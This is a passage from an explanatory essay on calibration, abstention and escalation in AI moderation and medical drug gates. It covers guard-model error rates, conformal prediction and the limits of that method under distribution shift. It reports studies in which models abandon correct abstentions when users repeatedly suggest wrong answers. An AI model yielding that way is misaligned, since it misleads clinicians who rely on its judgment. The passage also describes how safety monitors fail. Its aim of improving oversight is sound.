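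Hu rescaled the probabilities over only two labels, so low confidence in this test doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks a basis for its verdict. Hu also left out the ToxiGen items that people had rated 3 on a toxicity scale from 1 to 5. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes content that people found hard to classify.

Some of a label's probability does not depend on the content being judged. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In 4 of the 12 combinations, the swap changed the model's main error from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse. All four involved Gemma 2 or OLMo 2. A company could run the same check on its own moderation model before relying on a threshold.

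### Guard models

Guard models are trained specifically for moderation. Hu tested four of them on six of the benchmarks, leaving out Ethics. On the benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, their average ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general models. All four also flagged harmless content less often than the general models did on average.

The guard models were less consistent at catching harm. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, whose list of harms is much broader. For a user, the effect is similar to a drug gate releasing an order for an unfamiliar drug, because the guard labels something outside its scope as safe. The cause is different, though, since ShieldGemma may have understood the content and applied a policy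 that did not prohibit it.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard that works differently. Most guards read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". Their model, LLaDA-Guard, measures how well each label explains the text. The software hides some of the words, tells the model that the text is unsafe, and records how much probability the model gives to the hidden words. It then does the same with the label "safe". The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

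$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

If both labels are equally common, the probability that the text is unsafe is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Over seven datasets, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, compared with 0.0951 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard 8B. LLaDA-Guard was also less likely than some strong guards to react to a single alarming phrase. On harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 95% for Llama Guard 3, 80% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 77% for WildGuard.

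LLaDA-Guard's score loses information in the same way as softmax. The log-likelihoods in this table are invented.

| Text | Log-likelihood if unsafe | Log-likelihood if safe | Difference | P(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −40 | −45 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Unfamiliar, same length | −400 | −405 | 5 | 0.993 |

The model assigns the unfamiliar text a very low probability under either label, but the final probability is the same. Lek and colleagues recognise that a training loss based only on the difference between the two likelihoods allows both to be low, so they add a term that raises the likelihood of each text under its correct label. Their moderation score still uses only the difference.

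Unlike an ordinary guard, LLaDA-Guard computes the two likelihoods separately before subtracting them. A company could escalate any text for which the higher of the two likelihoods per word falls below a minimum. This rule would need to be tested separately, because a low likelihood might only reflect slang or spelling mistakes.

### Predicting an unsafe response

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a response was to turn out unsafe while a model was still writing it. To measure this risk, they had the model continue the same partial response 16 times and a judge model classify each result as safe or unsafe. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the risk was 0.25. They then trained ProbGuard, a separate model, to predict this figure from the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each step so far.

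Given ten tokens of a response by Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard had an average squared error of 0.014 on one dataset, compared with 0.115 for the best alternative. The comparison favours ProbGuard, because the researchers trained it to predict these shares and most of the alternatives have a different purpose. A fairer test of the output probabilities compares ProbGuard with a version that the researchers trained on the same target but gave only the tokens the model had written. That version's error was 0.016, so most of the improvement came from the training target rather than the extra probabilities. The probabilities helped somewhat more for responses from Llama 3, lowering the error from 0.029 to 0.023.

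ProbGuard's risk describes what a model is likely to write next, but not whether anyone can judge the result. If the judge model fails to recognise a new kind of harm, it will call all 16 responses safe, and the target will be 0, with no sign of uncertainty. The judge agreed with the dataset's labels 94.3% of the time on one test set, so such mistakes are possible even on familiar material.

In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues address escalation more directly by training a second model to predict when a moderator's verdict is wrong, using signals such as token probabilities and stated confidence. The system sends cases to human reviewers based on the predicted chance of error and practical limits such as the budget for review. It also tries to identify the causes of uncertainty, which could help a reviewer. Like P(IK), though, a predicted chance of error doesn't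 directly measure support.

None of the scores in *Safety-Flag*, LLaDA-Guard or ProbGuard therefore isolates content that the model cannot judge. A direct test would need to include items labelled as outside the model's knowledge and compare how often the system escalates them with how often it escalates items that are merely difficult.

### Holding an abstention in a medical conversation

Even when a model abstains, it may not keep to that decision. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this with 17 models, using questions from US and Indian medical exams (MedQA and MedMCQA) and difficult real cases published in JAMA's specialist journals.

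The researchers removed the right answer from each question. The model first chose between one wrong answer and "None of the Above". If it abstained, they suggested another wrong answer and asked whether it would keep its choice or switch, repeating this until no wrong answers were left. In a parallel test, the model had to defend the right answer instead. The table shows how often models made the correct choice at the start and kept it to the end.

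| Model | Kept right answer, MedQA | Kept abstention, MedQA | Kept right answer, JAMA cases | Kept abstention, JAMA cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.8% | 69.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8% | 33.8% | 60.2% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 52.6% | 40.9% | 38.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 41.0% | 25.0% | 38.9% | 19.8% |

Most models were much better at keeping a right answer than at keeping an abstention. Even a small weakness becomes serious when suggestions are repeated, because a model with a 90% chance of resisting each suggestion would still be abstaining after three of them only 73% of the time.

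The paper also reports that conversation lowered abstention on MedQA by about 32 percentage points, compared with asking everything at once. That figure is doubtful because the paper's abstention table lists the same single-question percentages as its accuracy table, down to the decimal. The reported drop may therefore compare abstention in a conversation with accuracy on the original questions. The figures in the table above don't depend on that baseline.

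In another test, the researchers waited until a model had abstained and then suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. A model that understood the case would switch only for the right answer. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 switched to 92.9% of right answers and 20.1% of wrong ones. GPT-4o switched to 94.4% and 53.0%. Qwen3 32B switched to 47.2% of each, so its change of mind contained no information about whether the suggestion was correct. (The paper's text gives some of these rates for MedQA, but its table lists them under the JAMA cases.)

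In the drug gate, a staff member might resubmit an order marked UNKNOWN with a note that the combination is probably fine. The model might then answer SAFE only because of the note. Software can prevent this by recording the first UNKNOWN as final and sending the order to the pharmacist. Guo, Yan and colleagues recorded only the models' choices, so the experiment doesn't show how the probability of abstaining changed between turns. The models also answered without written reasoning, so the results may not apply to a gate that permits it.

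*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests the initial choice without a conversation. The researchers took 68 medical questions and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. Clinicians checked that the altered questions still worked. All six models became less accurate, with the most robust dropping from 92.6% to 83.8% and the least robust from 80.9% to 42.6%. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because there were only 68 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the most robust model's drop runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

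Both medical studies, like the mathematics tests with no valid option, measure whether a model can reject a list of wrong answers. They don't measure whether it abstains when asked about a disease it knows nothing about, or what happens after an abstention reaches a clinician. Utah's pilot involves real cases, but its first phase doesn't test how well the system chooses which cases to hand to a physician.

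### Robots that ask for help

A robot that receives an ambiguous instruction has to decide whether to act or to ask. If someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl, picking the metal one could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for making this decision with a language model.

The model writes several possible next actions, each labeled with a letter. The software adds "an option not listed here", reads the model's probability for each letter, and keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. The robot carries out the action if only one remains, and asks a person to choose if several remain. The experiments included a UR5, an industrial robot arm, so some decisions led to physical movements.

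The extra option gives the model a correct choice to assign probability to, even when all the actions it proposed are bad. Like "None of the above", however, the option means that no other choice on the list is correct, not that the model doesn't know which one is.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. A hospital could apply the simplest version to its drug gate as follows:

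1. Collect n past orders whose correct answers are known, and choose an acceptable error rate α. Here n is 999 and α is 0.01.
2. Give each order a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q. With these numbers, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. Suppose that q is 0.92.
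4. For a new order, keep every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q, which is 0.08.

The gate acts if it keeps one answer and escalates if it keeps both.

| P(SAFE) | P(UNSAFE) | Answers kept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | SAFE | release |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | SAFE and UNSAFE | escalate |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | UNSAFE | block |

The method guarantees at least a 99% chance that the kept answers include the correct one. If the new order comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, nothing distinguishes it from them in advance, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. The gate keeps the correct answer if that score is among the lowest 990, which has a 99% chance of happening.

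This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. If the model is poor, many correct answers will have high scores, so q will rise, the gate will keep both answers more often, and the hospital will have more escalations. The argument does require enough labelled orders, at least 99 for an error rate of 1%. With fewer, the required position k is beyond the end of the list and the gate must keep both answers every time.

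UNKNOWN can be a third answer. The correct answer to a past order is always SAFE or UNSAFE, so UNKNOWN never counts as correct in the calibration, but it can still affect the decision. Suppose the model gives SAFE 0.60, UNKNOWN 0.38 and UNSAFE 0.02. With a threshold of 0.08, the gate keeps SAFE and UNKNOWN in its set, and the hospital can escalate any order whose set includes UNKNOWN. If an engineer dropped UNKNOWN from the set, only SAFE would remain and the gate would release the order.

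### What the guarantee leaves out

The 99% is an average over all orders. Suppose the gate handles 8,600 orders, 600 of which involve unfamiliar drugs. An error rate of 1% allows 86 mistakes. If all of them fell among the unfamiliar orders, the error rate there would be 14%, and the guarantee would still hold. Ortiz makes the same criticism of conformal methods, which control the average risk but don't ensure that a particular prediction is reliable given the information available for it.

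The guarantee also covers the set of answers, not the orders that the gate releases. When the gate keeps both answers, the set is always correct, but the pharmacist has to decide. If the gate released only 2,000 of the 8,600 orders and all 86 mistakes were among them, 4.3% of the released orders would be dangerous.

The most serious limit is the assumption that new orders come from the same source as the old ones. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that the cases are equally likely to arrive in any sequence. It fails when a newly approved drug enters the formulary. Suppose the model gives SAFE a probability of 0.995 for every pair involving new drugs, but 20% of those pairs are unsafe. The gate keeps SAFE, rejects UNSAFE because 0.005 is below 0.08, and releases all of these orders. The kept answer is right 80% of the time instead of 99%, and nothing in the calculation reveals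 the problem.

A separate calibration for unfamiliar drugs would fix this example. If the hospital had labels for at least 99 such orders, including some unsafe ones, about a fifth of the scores would be 0.995. The threshold would fall to 0.005, so the gate would keep both answers and every unfamiliar order would go to the pharmacist. This works even though the model's probabilities don't reflect its ignorance. But the hospital would have to know which orders are unfamiliar, in which case it could send them to the pharmacist without any calibration.

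Researchers have developed versions of conformal prediction for changing conditions. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) cites several.

- *Conformal prediction under covariate shift* gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. It can't help with new drugs if no past case resembles them.
- *Adaptive conformal inference under distribution shift* adjusts the threshold as errors come to light. The drug gate would learn of most errors only after it had released dangerous orders, unless pharmacists regularly checked a sample.
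- Robust methods assume a limit on how far new cases can differ from old ones and set the threshold for the worst case within that limit. In the example, 7% of the orders involve drugs that the calibration set lacks. If the model could be wrong about all of them, no threshold could guarantee more than 93% correct, short of escalating nearly everything.

### KnowNo's successors

One line of later work on robots tries to make the robot ask for help less often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) builds conformal prediction into the language model's fine-tuning, so that the model learns to give probabilities that leave fewer options above the threshold. In its experiments, the fine-tuned models had smaller prediction sets and needed less help than the alternatives.

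For a drug gate, this would mean fewer escalations at the same guaranteed error rate, as long as new orders resembled the calibration set. On unfamiliar orders, a smaller answer set could do harm, because a model that has learned to narrow its answers to one will release more orders without escalating them, and the guarantee no longer limits how many of those are wrong.

The other line of work deals with conditions that differ from those in the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction to plan in such environments. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* addresses changes that the robot itself can cause. When a robot starts to move differently, the people around it may do so too, and earlier data no longer describes them. A drug gate could have the same effect. If doctors learn that it releases certain orders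 automatically, they may submit more of them or check them less carefully. The hospital would then need to collect new calibration data after the gate goes into use. *SafePath* (2025) extends the approach beyond household tasks by applying conformal prediction to navigation with language models.

### What a second signal is worth

An invented example shows how much harm orders for unfamiliar drugs can cause and how much of it a second signal could prevent. Suppose the gate releases 8,600 orders because the model gives SAFE a probability of at least 0.99 for each one. Of these, 0.2% of the 8,000 orders for familiar drugs are unsafe, compared with 20% of the 600 orders for unfamiliar drugs.

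The hospital then adds an unfamiliarity signal, such as a probe or a search of the medical literature. The signal escalates 70% of the unfamiliar orders and, by mistake, 5% of the familiar ones. The example assumes for now that, within each group, the signal is equally likely to escalate safe and unsafe orders.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders above the threshold | 8,000 | 600 | 8,600 |
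| Unsafe orders among them | 16 | 120 | 136 |
| Orders that the signal escalates | 400 | 420 | 820 |
| Unsafe orders still released | 15.2 | 36 | 51.2 |

The signal reduces the number of dangerous orders the gate releases from 136 to about 51. Without it, 88% of the dangerous orders released involve unfamiliar drugs, which account for only 7% of all orders. Each policy's total loss can be calculated from the three-action rule, which assigns a loss of 100 to releasing an unsafe order and 1 to a pharmacist's check.

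| Policy | Dangerous releases | Escalations | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all 8,600 | 136 | 0 | 13,600 |
| Add the unfamiliarity signal | about 51 | 820 | about 5,940 |
| Escalate all 8,600 | 0 | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| Escalate exactly the unfamiliar orders | 16 | 600 | 2,200 |

The gate without the signal leads to a greater loss than having no gate and sending every order to the pharmacist, which would lose 8,600. The signal cuts the loss by more than half. Nearly all the benefit comes from unfamiliar orders, where each check adds a loss of 1 and prevents an average loss of 20. Checking a familiar order also adds 1 but prevents an average loss of only 0.2, so the 400 mistaken escalations add a net loss of 320.

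As a yes-or-no detector of unfamiliar orders, the signal in this example is good but not perfect, with an AUROC of 0.825. The commit–abstain margin had a similar average AUROC of 0.81, but for detecting unanswerable questions rather than unfamiliar drugs. Even a perfect list of unfamiliar drugs would miss the 16 dangerous orders for familiar drugs, where the model makes ordinary mistakes.

With the signal added, the gate still releases 180 unfamiliar orders, and 20% of those are unsafe. Across all released orders the unsafe share is 0.66%, so a hospital that monitored only the overall rate would conclude that the gate met its 1% target.

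The result also depends on the assumption that the signal catches safe and unsafe orders equally often, which could easily be false. A signal based on the model's internal states might miss the orders where the model has a false memory of the drug, and those may be the most dangerous. If the signal still escalates 70% of unfamiliar orders but catches only half of the unsafe ones, the gate releases about 75 dangerous orders and the total loss is 8,340, barely better than sending everything to the pharmacist. The hospital should therefore measure what share of unsafe unfamiliar orders the signal catches, as well as its share of unfamiliar orders overall.
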